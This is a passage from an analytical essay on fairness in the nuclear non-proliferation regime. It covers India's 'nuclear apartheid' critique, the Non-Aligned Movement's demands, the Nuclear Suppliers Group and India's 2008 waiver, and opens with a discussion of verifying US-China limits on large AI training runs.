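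| Expiry date | The NPT's initial 25-year term | Repeated chances to renegotiate | A race as the date approaches |
| Shared pause | Ban on intermediate-range missiles | Time and lower risk | Freezes the existing ranking |

### Why a leader might refuse

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* examines a weaker duty than any of these, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring. The arrangement plausibly suits both countries if they expect AI development to continue, neither thinks a small temporary lead will bring a lasting monopoly, and they would lose more from an emergency response to a surprise than they would gain from secrecy. But the analysis accepts that a large enough lead might be decisive.

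A simple inequality shows why that possibility matters. Let S be what a state expects to save by avoiding emergency responses, and L the value of a lasting lead, which the other side would lose. Let o be the chance that the state could win such a lead through a secret run of its own, and r the chance that its rival could. Mutual declaration removes both chances, so it benefits the state if

S > (o − r) × L.

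This example uses invented values of 10 for S and 500 for L. If both countries have the same chance of a breakthrough, the right-hand side is zero and both should agree. A country that is behind should agree even more readily. A country whose chance is 3 percentage points higher than its rival's would give up 15 to save 10, so it would refuse. With these values, an advantage of more than 2 points makes secrecy worthwhile.

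The duty is therefore least attractive to the state that others most want to bind. The United States might still accept it if American officials concluded that no lead would last, or if secret training runs became dangerous to whoever conducted them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections when neither expected to gain a decisive advantage.

### Whether anyone could check the leaders

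Baker is cautiously optimistic about verification. He compared nuclear inspection systems for non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans, and found that the strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail, including the IAEA's original agreements, under which inspectors examined declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Governments strengthened the system after learning in 1991 how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

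He draws two lessons for rules on AI training with large numbers of chips. Researchers should develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing trade secrets, and governments should set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can expand later. By his rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections do. He argues that, with this preparation, each foreseeable difficulty would be no worse than one that some nuclear system has already overcome.

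This list of preparations is useful, but the conclusion is too reassuring. Each nuclear inspection system overcame only some of the difficulties that an AI inspection system might face all at once. Missile inspectors dealt with great military secrecy but only had to count large objects. IAEA inspectors track material inside complex plants, but mostly in countries without weapons secrets to protect. Inspectors of American and Chinese data centres would need to understand complex activity in places where both governments have a great deal to hide.

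The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than "no known major failure" suggests. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing weapons under the Additional Protocol, so the strongest IAEA system has rarely been tested against a state determined to cheat. Even in cooperative countries, the system works slowly. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both types of agreement had undeclared nuclear activities. The agency also relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites. The United States and China could use their intelligence services to watch each other, but most restricted states could not do the same and would have to trust one leading state's account of the other.

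Later work has made the technical agenda more specific. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, so that one layer could catch what another missed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated 24 November by American, Chinese and other experts, groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and reports that they vary in maturity and still need research and testing. The cooperation between American and Chinese experts is itself encouraging, because neither government is likely to trust monitoring equipment that only the other side has designed.

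### What governments have proposed or accepted

In September 2026, a set of proposals drew attention as a nuclear-style plan for AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The original, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, presents an American and a Chinese perspective, so the proposals are not quite a joint plan.

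Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that control them, and wants a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. States have argued for sixty years over what "good faith" means in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supports his case for a shared definition.

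These are sensible ways to avoid an accidental war, but despite the headline they have little in common with IAEA safeguards. The reported proposals would not inspect data centres, track chips or limit training, and they offer third countries nothing beyond a lower risk of war between the two powers. The hotline might not work. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, notes that Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

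Official talks have been just as limited. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that places some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (July 2026) replies that this would wrongly treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and considers even an agreed set of red lines too ambitious for the next phase. That is probably a fair judgement of what the two governments will accept soon, but it leaves out the duties that would matter most to other countries.

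The chip export controls now in force in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan contain no reciprocal duty. They restrict foreign buyers and the companies that supply them, but do not cap training at home or admit foreign inspectors. Even the repealed AI Diffusion Rule, which let American officials examine approved companies' records abroad, gave other governments no right to examine anything in the United States. Domestic AI laws do place duties on developers, but developers owe them to their regulators, not to the countries that the chip controls restrict. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the European Union, the United States and China have all introduced audits or reporting requirements, but that self-reporting cannot replace external verification.

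Before the September summit, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press's *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. China therefore had no opening in those talks to ask what obligations the United States would accept in return for keeping the controls.

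## The charge of discrimination made by India and the Non-Aligned Movement

Critics called the NPT discriminatory before it opened for signature. India has never joined the treaty and gives discrimination as its reason. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states that negotiates as a bloc at NPT meetings, makes the same charge, although almost all its members belong to the treaty. India objects mainly to the treaty's design, and the Movement mainly to how the nuclear-weapon states behave under it.

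### Four complaints under one word

The charge of discrimination covers at least four complaints, each with a different remedy.

| Complaint | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal status | China may keep its bombs as a member, but India could not | A single class of states |
| Unequal duties | Brazil must open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors, but Britain need not | The same inspections for everyone |
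| Unkept promises | The nuclear-weapon states undertook in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals and have set no date | Disarmament |
| Rules applied selectively | Washington supports civil enrichment in South Korea and opposes it in Iran | Consistent enforcement |

A government that complains about unkept promises accepts the treaty and wants others to carry it out, while one that complains about unequal status would object even if every member complied fully. Reforms can also remove one complaint and leave another. If Britain accepted the same inspections as Brazil, their duties would be more equal, but only Britain would still be allowed to keep warheads.

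### India's case from Trivedi to Gandhi

In May 1965, before either superpower had submitted a draft treaty, India told the UN what a fair one should contain:

- Nuclear powers would not transfer weapons or the technology to make them.
- They would not use nuclear weapons against states that had none.
- The UN would protect states under nuclear threat.
- Nuclear powers would make tangible progress on disarmament, including a complete test ban, a freeze on production and substantial cuts.
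- Other states would not acquire or make nuclear weapons.

Four of these five points concerned the nuclear powers or the UN. The NPT kept the ban on transfers and other states' renunciation of nuclear weapons, reduced disarmament to a duty to negotiate, and left out the promises of non-use and UN protection.

V. C. Trivedi, India's representative at the Geneva disarmament talks, argued that the growth of existing arsenals was itself proliferation, and the most dangerous part of it. In his view, a treaty that stopped a sixth country from making its first bomb while five others made thousands would miss most of the problem. In 1967 he also attacked the proposed ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. He accepted that peaceful explosives used the same technology as weapons, but he wanted the treaty to prohibit only the weapons. Otherwise, he argued, the nuclear powers would have a monopoly on nuclear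 explosions for civil engineering as well as on nuclear arms.

Trivedi's point about existing arsenals was sound, and the size of the American stockpile at the time supports it. His defence of peaceful explosions was much weaker, because outsiders cannot distinguish a peaceful nuclear device from a bomb. An exemption would have allowed any member to develop a bomb legally, and India itself called its 1974 test peaceful.

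Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi offered the most constructive version of India's case in June 1988, when he presented the UN General Assembly with a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010. In the first stage, lasting until 1994, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic arsenals, and all countries would stop producing nuclear weapons and the material for them. The other nuclear powers would join the process by 2000, and the remaining weapons would be eliminated over the following decade. A new treaty would replace the NPT and bind the nuclear powers to this timetable and every other state, including India, not to build weapons.

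Gandhi was therefore willing to accept unequal status for 22 years. He objected to inequality with no end date, so his position was closer to the Non-Aligned Movement's than to the one India adopted ten years later. The nuclear powers did not take up the plan. According to later accounts by Indian officials and historians, Gandhi authorised scientists in 1989 to prepare usable weapons. He may have been sincere both in offering to give up the bomb if others did and in preparing to build it if they refused.

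### Jaswant Singh's argument

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan carried out its own tests at the end of the month. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon afterwards foreign minister, published the best-known defence of the Indian tests in the American journal Foreign Affairs. The argument of Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, can be set out as follows:

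1. Every state's security interests are equal and legitimate.
2. Nuclear deterrence provides security, as the nuclear powers show by continuing to rely on it.
3. The nuclear powers do not intend to disarm, and the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 made their weapons permanently legitimate.
4. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and no ally whose weapons protect it.
5. The non-proliferation regime failed to stop China from helping Pakistan build the bomb.
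6. Therefore, until all states disarm, India is entitled to nuclear weapons of its own.

Singh uses "nuclear apartheid" to mean the difference in security between states that have nuclear protection, their own or an ally's, and states that have none. He describes a protected zone stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and adds the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, which are protected by American weapons. In his account, China has its own weapons, and only Africa and southern Asia are left out. Germany is therefore on the privileged side, even though it is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

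Parts of this map are wrong. Singh counts Latin America as protected because its states belong to the Organization of American States, but the organization is not a nuclear alliance, and Latin America had banned nuclear weapons from its territory. He also calls India the only country sandwiched between two nuclear powers, but Mongolia borders only Russia and China, and it declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992. A dangerous location does not by itself compel a state to build a bomb, although India had fought wars with both of its nuclear neighbours and Mongolia had not recently fought either of its own.

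The evidence about China and Pakistan is stronger. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, before Article I bound it, and a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enrichment machines in the mid-1990s, after China had joined the treaty. The United States decided against sanctions for the sale. Singh could fairly complain that the rules were applied selectively, since a nuclear-weapon state had helped arm India's rival without penalty.

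His premise about deterrence exposes an inconsistency in the nuclear powers' position, since they rely on these weapons while telling other states they would be safer without them. But their belief in deterrence does not prove that a bomb would make India safer. A critique in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, argued that India was already more secure than a decade earlier because of better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, and that India's own doctrine had called deterrence "abhorrent". A year after the tests, Indian and Pakistani troops fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir, in a war that the bomb may have kept small but did not prevent.

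Singh also objected to the 1996 test ban treaty, which the five nuclear-weapon states accepted only after conducting most of the world's more than 2,000 tests. The treaty cannot enter into force unless India ratifies it, and Singh claimed that this condition imposed an obligation on India without its consent. The condition put India under diplomatic pressure, but his legal claim is weak because India could refuse to ratify and has done so ever since without breaking any rule.

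The conclusion raises a wider problem, because any state with a nuclear-armed enemy and no protector could use the same argument. Singh accepted this for Pakistan, which he also called a nuclear-weapon state. In 2005 and 2006, however, India voted against Iran at the IAEA, arguing that Iran had to honour the treaty it had signed. This position is legally consistent, since India never signed the treaty, but it is harder to reconcile with the principle that all states have an equal claim to security.

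### India's position now

Indian diplomats still tell the UN General Assembly that India cannot join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. They describe nuclear weapons as an integral part of India's security until all states disarm without discrimination. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, though its 2003 doctrine allows nuclear retaliation for a biological or chemical attack. It supports talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons and has not tested since 1998. Singh wrote in 1998 that India already observed the substance of the test ban treaty and only had to sign it, but India still has not done so.

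India also stayed out of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, even though the treaty applies the same rules to every member, as India had long demanded. Officially, India objects that the treaty lacks proper verification and that disarmament talks belong in Geneva, where all the nuclear-armed states take part. These objections are reasonable, since a ban without the nuclear powers would leave China's arsenal untouched. They also show that India now puts its own deterrent ahead of equal treatment.

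Some Indian analysts have moved away from Singh's hostility to the treaty. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a brief from a defence institute in New Delhi that does not speak for the government, says that the 1995 extension "institutionalised an unequal bargain" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But it calls the NPT the cornerstone of the global nuclear order and expresses concern about its declining credibility. India has practical reasons to share this concern. It does not want more nuclear-armed states nearby, and a 2008 exemption lets it buy foreign reactors and fuel without joining the treaty.

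### What the Non-Aligned Movement asks for

India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, but the Movement's statements at NPT conferences come only from members that have joined the treaty, and India and Pakistan have not. Indonesia coordinated 118 states at the 2026 review conference, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. When the conference failed, the Indonesian foreign ministry argued that the non-nuclear-weapon states had met strict obligations and that the nuclear-weapon states must therefore meet theirs.

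#### Disarmament

Uganda delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's opening speech, *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), on 27 April 2026. It called disarmament the Movement's highest priority and said that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy" from that larger aim. The Movement wants a convention that eliminates nuclear weapons in phases within a specified time, much as Gandhi proposed in 1988. Until then, it wants the nuclear-weapon states to report regularly on their arsenals in a standard format, with other members able to question the reports. In 2025 it had also asked for benchmarks and deadlines.

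The Movement considers the modernisation of nuclear forces a new arms race and a clear violation of Article VI. This goes further than the article's wording, which does not mention modernisation. However, a state that builds new weapons while avoiding talks will struggle to show good faith. The Movement also expressed grave concern that nuclear-weapon states are integrating AI into their nuclear command systems, and asked for full human control.

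Uganda insisted that extending the treaty indefinitely did not allow states to keep nuclear arsenals indefinitely. Singh believed the opposite, that the extension had legitimised those arsenals for ever. Although Singh came closer to describing what would happen in practice, the Movement has the better reading of the treaty, because Article VI applies to the nuclear-weapon states for as long as the treaty lasts and no article gives them a right to their weapons.

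#### Inspection and peaceful use

On 4 May, Indonesia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement in two of the conference's committees. In the Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) on peaceful use, Indonesia claimed a sovereign right to a full national fuel cycle, including enrichment, and asked the conference to reject any restrictions on exchanging equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. It described peaceful use as part of the "grand bargain" and complained about export controls that small groups of suppliers write without including the buyers.

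The Movement also wanted a higher target for the IAEA's technical assistance fund. It warned against using small modular reactors as an excuse to impose new conditions on developing countries. It also held that any decision to share fuel-cycle plants internationally should require consensus, which would let a single state, such as Iran, block an arrangement that replaced national enrichment.

In its other *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Movement asked the nuclear-weapon states to accept full IAEA inspection of their peaceful nuclear activities, as the treaty's other members do. It also called comprehensive safeguards agreements the universal standard, so suppliers should not refuse goods to a country that lacks the more intrusive Additional Protocol. Full inspection in the nuclear-weapon states would address the unequal duties, but it would add costs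 for an agency with a limited budget. Barring suppliers from setting further conditions is harder to defend, because comprehensive agreements alone failed to reveal Iraq's secret programme before 1991.

The complaint against unilateral rules is stronger. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the conference, objects to prescriptions that some states impose on others and calls for multilateral solutions. Suppliers may have good reasons for their conditions, but buyers cannot vote on them or appeal them.

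#### Security assurances

A negative security assurance is a nuclear power's promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Security assurances against the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons* (2023) sets out the members' claim that they are entitled to a universal, unconditional, irrevocable and legally binding assurance because they gave up the nuclear option by joining the treaty. Until they receive one, the Movement wants the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

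In 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states separately pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. Four of them kept an exception for a state that attacks alongside a nuclear-armed ally. The Movement calls all five pledges limited and conditional, which is unfair to China, whose pledge had no such exception. But none of the pledges is a treaty, and a government can revise its own. The Movement's paper cites Britain, which announced in 2021 that it would raise its warhead ceiling by up to 44 percent and reserved the right to review its pledge.

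This is one of the Movement's best arguments, because the nuclear powers would give up much less by making a binding promise than by disarming, and the promise would give something specific to states that have no nuclear ally. Members of the Latin American treaty already have such a promise. All five nuclear powers have ratified a protocol that bars them from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against those states, though some added their own interpretations. The Movement wants them to ratify the corresponding protocols for other regions and withdraw such interpretations.

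#### Universality

The Movement asks the four states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states "without any condition and further delay". These states include India, a founding member of the Movement that considers this status unjust. The Movement also criticises nuclear-weapon states for supplying countries outside the treaty, and demands a complete ban on nuclear transfers to any of them whose facilities are not under safeguards. Article III of the treaty requires safeguards only on the material supplied, although according to Indonesia's statement the treaty already contains this ban.

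The Movement focuses mostly on Israel, which it wants to renounce nuclear weapons and open its facilities to inspection. It still blames the United States, Britain and Canada for blocking agreement on the Middle East in 2015. It also objects to nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps nuclear bombs in some NATO countries whose own aircraft could deliver them in war. The Movement says this violates Articles I and II. The United States replies that it keeps control of the bombs in peacetime and that the treaty would no longer apply in a general war.

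Singh and the Movement both see an inequality among states without their own bombs, because some have nuclear protection and others do not. The Movement wants to end that protection, whereas Singh used it to justify an Indian bomb.

### Whether members consented to the inequality

Defenders of the NPT point out that the inequality is older than the treaty. Five states had the bomb by 1964, and they would have kept it if negotiations had failed. But before 1968 any country could lawfully try to catch up, whereas the treaty prohibited its non-nuclear members from trying and gave the five powers a legal basis to cite when they acted against a member that did.

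Members agreed to this change, and in 1995 they extended the treaty without a vote. Thomas Graham led the American campaign for extension, and Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the result partly to a belief that additional nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Because the members consented, the nuclear powers did not simply impose the treaty on them. India never consented, so this does not settle its objection, but the treaty does not bind India either. India's main material disadvantage was in nuclear trade.

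Some states also joined the treaty under pressure. Ukraine joined in 1994, during an economic collapse, after Washington and Moscow had both pressed it to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory. West Germany and Japan joined while they needed American protection. In international law, pressure invalidates a treaty only if it involves the threat or use of force, so these commitments remain valid. But they are weaker evidence of fairness than an agreement between states that could all have refused without serious harm.

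Pressure does little to explain why the many members that had no wish for a bomb joined the treaty. Most African and Latin American governments had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of their regions, and they wrote regional treaties to do so. They agreed to non-proliferation and now complain about what they received in return. By joining, they did not consent to the nuclear-weapon states' failure to meet their own obligations.

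### Who gains from the limited spread

States without nuclear weapons arguably gain most from the treaty, because they would be defenceless in a world where many others had them. Today's nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be as many as 25 such states by the 1970s, which would have formed 300 pairs. Many of those pairs would have been friendly, but each additional weapons programme brings new risks of accident, theft and misjudgement. If all states had an equal right to nuclear weapons, most would be worse off.

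The Non-Aligned Movement, like the treaty's defenders, wants no new nuclear powers. But it compares the present with a world that has no nuclear weapons, while the defenders compare it with a world that has more of them. Both comparisons are reasonable, since a country such as Ghana would presumably prefer no nuclear-armed states to nine, and nine to 25. The question is whether the unequal treaty makes complete disarmament more or less likely.

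Singh answered that the 1995 extension removed any pressure on the five to disarm. The record since then supports him on the nuclear-weapon states' unkept promises. But the Indian and Pakistani arsenals also made complete disarmament harder, because any plan must now satisfy two more governments that have a dispute of their own. South Africa remains the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it did so when its leaders no longer felt threatened and were about to hand over power. Neither extending the five states' privilege indefinitely nor adding nuclear powers seems to bring elimination closer.

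Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) that the regime needs fairness to succeed, because states that think its burdens unjust have less reason to support stronger rules. An unequal arrangement can be tolerable if the states it restricts see it as a step towards disarmament, but it loses legitimacy as that prospect fades. When the 2026 conference ended, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, similarly told the nuclear-weapon states that it was "simply wrong" to assume others would keep their obligations regardless, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*.

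That warning may be too strong as a forecast, because few members have broken their promise not to build weapons. Tannenwald's narrower claim is easier to support, since Brazil's refusal of wider inspections shows how a sense of unfairness can block improvements without driving any member out of the treaty.

### Whether India's motives weaken its case

The principles India argued for also kept its nuclear options open. Trivedi defended peaceful nuclear explosions while Indian scientists were interested in carrying one out. By Singh's own account, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri had begun investigating an underground explosion after China's first test. In 1968, when Indira Gandhi explained India's refusal to join the treaty, she told parliament that India would be guided by its own judgement and by national security.

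Status mattered as well. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". Others point to the electoral interests of Vajpayee's party, which had come to power two months earlier. Singh denied that domestic politics played any part, arguing that one simple device would have been enough to impress voters. Strobe Talbott, the American official who negotiated with Singh after the tests, describes the tests in a book chapter published by Brookings (2016) as a product of long-festering differences over the rules.

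India's own nuclear ambitions do not invalidate its argument that Article IX is arbitrary, but they matter more in judging what India wanted in its place. In 1965 and 1988 India asked the nuclear powers to give up their advantage. In 1998 it chose to share that advantage, and Singh called the result "an objective reality" that needed no one's recognition. India's campaign against the treaty softened considerably once it had the bomb and access to nuclear trade, though these gains would not have satisfied a country that objected only to unequal status.

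### The uses and limits of the apartheid metaphor

Indian politicians and writers spoke of "nuclear apartheid" long before Singh made the phrase famous. The phrase links the NPT to a system of racial rule that India had opposed since the 1940s, and implies that the treaty's restrictions reflect a view of who can be trusted with dangerous technology. Western commentary has sometimes given grounds for that suspicion by describing Western governments as safe owners of nuclear weapons and Asian and Middle Eastern ones as too emotional or unstable to have them.

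Colonial history partly supports the metaphor. Countries that gained independence in the early 1960s had no realistic chance of testing a bomb before 1967. Several nuclear powers also tested their weapons on land where the inhabitants had little or no say, as France did in Algeria, Britain in Aboriginal areas of Australia and the United States in the Marshall Islands.

Shampa Biswas, a political scientist at Whitman College, examined the phrase "nuclear apartheid" in a 2001 article, *"Nuclear Apartheid" as Political Position*. She accepts that it draws attention to a real hierarchy that the usual talk of responsible and irresponsible states conceals. But she also argues that Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party used race as a political resource. By presenting India as a victim of exclusion abroad, the party could unite the nation behind the bomb and distract attention from its own exclusion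 of Muslims at home. In her account, the phrase can also serve a government that wants a better place within the unjust order it criticizes.

The comparison also fails in some important ways. Apartheid classified people by race and gave them no choice, whereas the NPT classifies states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, which privileges China and restricts Sweden, and it lets members leave. Equal citizenship was good in itself for black South Africans, but an equal right to build nuclear weapons would endanger everyone. Abolishing the nuclear states' privilege is the remedy that most resembles the end of apartheid, and it is closer to what the Movement demanded than to what India did.

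South Africa's first majority government, whose members had lived under apartheid, supported the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 and proposed the disarmament principles that helped other states accept it. It judged that an unequal treaty with disarmament commitments was worth keeping. Many of its diplomats later had reason to regret how little the nuclear-weapon states did to meet those commitments.

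### Two states and one date

A thought experiment can separate the cut-off date from the other differences between real countries. Two states, Arden and Corvia, have the same population and wealth, and each has a nuclear-armed enemy on its border. Neither has attacked anyone or helped another state get the bomb. Arden exploded its first device on 1 January 1966, a year before the cut-off. Corvia's scientists worked more slowly and exploded theirs on 1 January 1968. Both states now want to join the NPT.

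Arden can keep its weapons when it joins the treaty, refuse most inspections and veto any amendment. Corvia must destroy its weapons before joining and open all its nuclear activities to inspectors. The two states have acted the same way and pose the same danger, so neither conduct nor danger can justify the difference.

Corvia can never qualify, because it had not tested a weapon by the end of 1966. A defender could compare this cutoff to a voting age, which also has to be set somewhere, but every 17-year-old eventually reaches the voting age. The worry about rewarding proliferation is a better reason to refuse Corvia, but it doesn't explain why Arden should keep its weapons indefinitely. Requiring both states to disarm would discourage imitators at least as well.

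The remaining reason is that Arden will not give up its weapons, and other states would rather have it inside the treaty than outside. They may be wise to accept this arrangement, but it gives Arden no moral claim to its position. If the treaty required Arden to dismantle its arsenal within 22 years, as Gandhi's plan proposed, Corvia would still have a complaint, but about a temporary disadvantage that served a common purpose. If Corvia had been Arden's colony until 1960, its complaint would be stronger, because the cutoff date would preserve the effects of an earlier injustice.

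A third state, Delmar, borders Corvia and has never wanted a bomb. Recognising Corvia's weapons would make Corvia and Arden equal, but Delmar would gain nothing and might feel less safe. Delmar would want both to disarm.

China and India differ in more than the dates of their first tests. India used plutonium from its Canadian reactor for the 1974 test, so its conduct was not as blameless as Corvia's. Its complaint of unequal status still holds, because Article IX would have denied it nuclear-weapon-state status even if its conduct had been blameless. But the complaint does not establish a right to keep its own bomb, since China and India would also be equal if neither had one.

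## Supplier groups and exceptions for favoured states

A country that cannot build its own reactor can use its Article IV right only if someone agrees to sell it one. The treaty leaves each supplier to judge what it can safely export. When the main suppliers agree on their conditions beforehand, buyers have no one else to buy from, and the suppliers have narrowed the right without amending the treaty.

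### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's 1974 test showed exporters that a buyer could turn civil help into a bomb. The NPT's export rule offered no protection because it bound only treaty members, and France, a major supplier, had not joined. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London. By 1978 fifteen states had published common guidelines. This arrangement became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members, including China, Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan and South Africa.

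Each member applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export law. Before selling a reactor, fuel or enrichment equipment, a supplier must obtain a promise of peaceful use, protection against theft and a say over any resale. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group added controls on goods with both civil and nuclear uses, such as precision machine tools. It also decided that any buyer except the five nuclear-weapon states must have safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The NPT's non-nuclear members already met that condition, but it closed most of the market to India, Israel and Pakistan.

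The group's limits on enrichment also affect NPT members. The early guidelines called only for restraint by suppliers, but since 2011 they have included criteria for buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology. A buyer must belong to the NPT, have no serious unresolved breach of its safeguards agreement, and have the Additional Protocol in force, although the protocol is voluntary under the treaty. Even a buyer that meets these criteria should normally receive a "black box", a plant it can run but not copy.

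Argentina and Brazil refused to sign the Additional Protocol. As members of the group they could have blocked the new criteria, and they obtained wording that accepts their joint inspection agency as a substitute for the time being. Egypt also refuses the protocol, but it is not a member and won no such concession. This difference in treatment is the best evidence for the complaint that outsiders must follow rules they did not make. Suppliers answer that nobody is obliged to sell enrichment plants, which is correct in law. But when nearly all suppliers refuse together, the buyer has few competitors to turn to, and the effect is much like a prohibition.

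The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so one member can block a new rule or a new member. But the group cannot force members to follow its guidelines. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur power station under an exception for urgent safety needs. Most other members thought the exception did not apply, but they could not stop the shipment.

### How India got its exception

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would reopen civil nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities, open the civil ones to inspection, sign an Additional Protocol, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and keep enrichment technology from states that lacked it. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the suppliers' rules.

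India published its separation plan in March 2006. Under the plan, it would open 14 of its 22 power reactors in operation or under construction to inspectors by 2014. The other eight stayed closed to inspectors, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India chose which facilities to call civil. It also agreed to close the Canadian-supplied reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test, and did so in 2010.

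The US Congress changed the law in December 2006, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement with India in August 2008. The suppliers, who then numbered 45, still had to agree. Their first meeting, in late August, failed because Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others wanted conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. American officials lobbied the reluctant governments, and India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test. On 6 September 2008 the group agreed to a waiver. Members could now sell to India's inspected civil facilities even though its other facilities remained closed to inspectors. A new test would lead to consultations among the suppliers, but would not automatically cancel the waiver.

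Unanimous agreement would have been unlikely if the 45 governments had decided independently. Even if each had a 95 percent chance of accepting an exception, the chance that all would accept is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent. But the governments did not decide independently. Once the larger powers had agreed, the remaining objectors did not want to be blamed for blocking the exception. A consensus rule protects small members only as long as they can withstand that pressure.

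India has had less success in joining the group. It applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. At that year's meeting in Seoul, China insisted that members first agree on criteria for all applicants outside the NPT, and some other members also had doubts. The group has admitted neither country. Any member can veto new members, so if India were admitted alone, it could keep Pakistan out indefinitely.

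### Two verdicts on the exception

Ashley Tellis, an Indian-born American strategist who advised the US government during the negotiations, judges the US-India nuclear deal favourably. In *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement*, Tellis (2023) recalls fears that the deal would wreck the non-proliferation regime, and observes that the regime survived while relations between the two countries improved greatly in diplomacy, defence and technology. He adds that India "vastly benefited". The United States gained less commercially than it had expected. India's Parliament debated a liability law in 2010, just as a court ruling revived memories of the Bhopal gas disaster, and the resulting law let plant operators seek compensation from their suppliers after an accident. American companies stayed away, while Russia's state company kept building. India replaced the law in December 2025.

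Critics say India received the access to nuclear trade that other states had earned by giving up the bomb. Brazil may buy reactors because it renounced nuclear weapons and opened all its nuclear activities to inspectors. India may also buy them, though it keeps its arsenal and eight of its power reactors are closed to inspectors. The Diplomatic Insight's *India and the Quiet Erosion of Non-Proliferation Order*, an opinion article by a researcher at a Pakistani think tank, calls this "strategic exceptionalism" and asks why other states outside the treaty cannot have the same terms if they accept the same safeguards.

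India's exception can be defended on the ground that Pakistan's record was worse, because the network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the suppliers never made good conduct a general condition that Pakistan or Israel could try to meet. They exempted only India, and in doing so departed from a principle all NPT members had adopted in 1995, that new nuclear supply should require safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear material.

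Critics also warned that imported uranium would free India's scarce domestic supply for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without a waiver, so the waiver may not have been the main cause of India's buildup.

Tellis is right that the regime survived, since no state left the NPT over the deal. But survival is a low standard, and the exception did harm. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an older agreement permitted them, and after 2008 the United States was in a weak position to object. The critics' objection about fairness also holds whether or not the regime was damaged. A government that had renounced the bomb could see that a country important enough to Washington had obtained the main commercial reward for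 renouncing it while keeping its weapons.

### AUKUS

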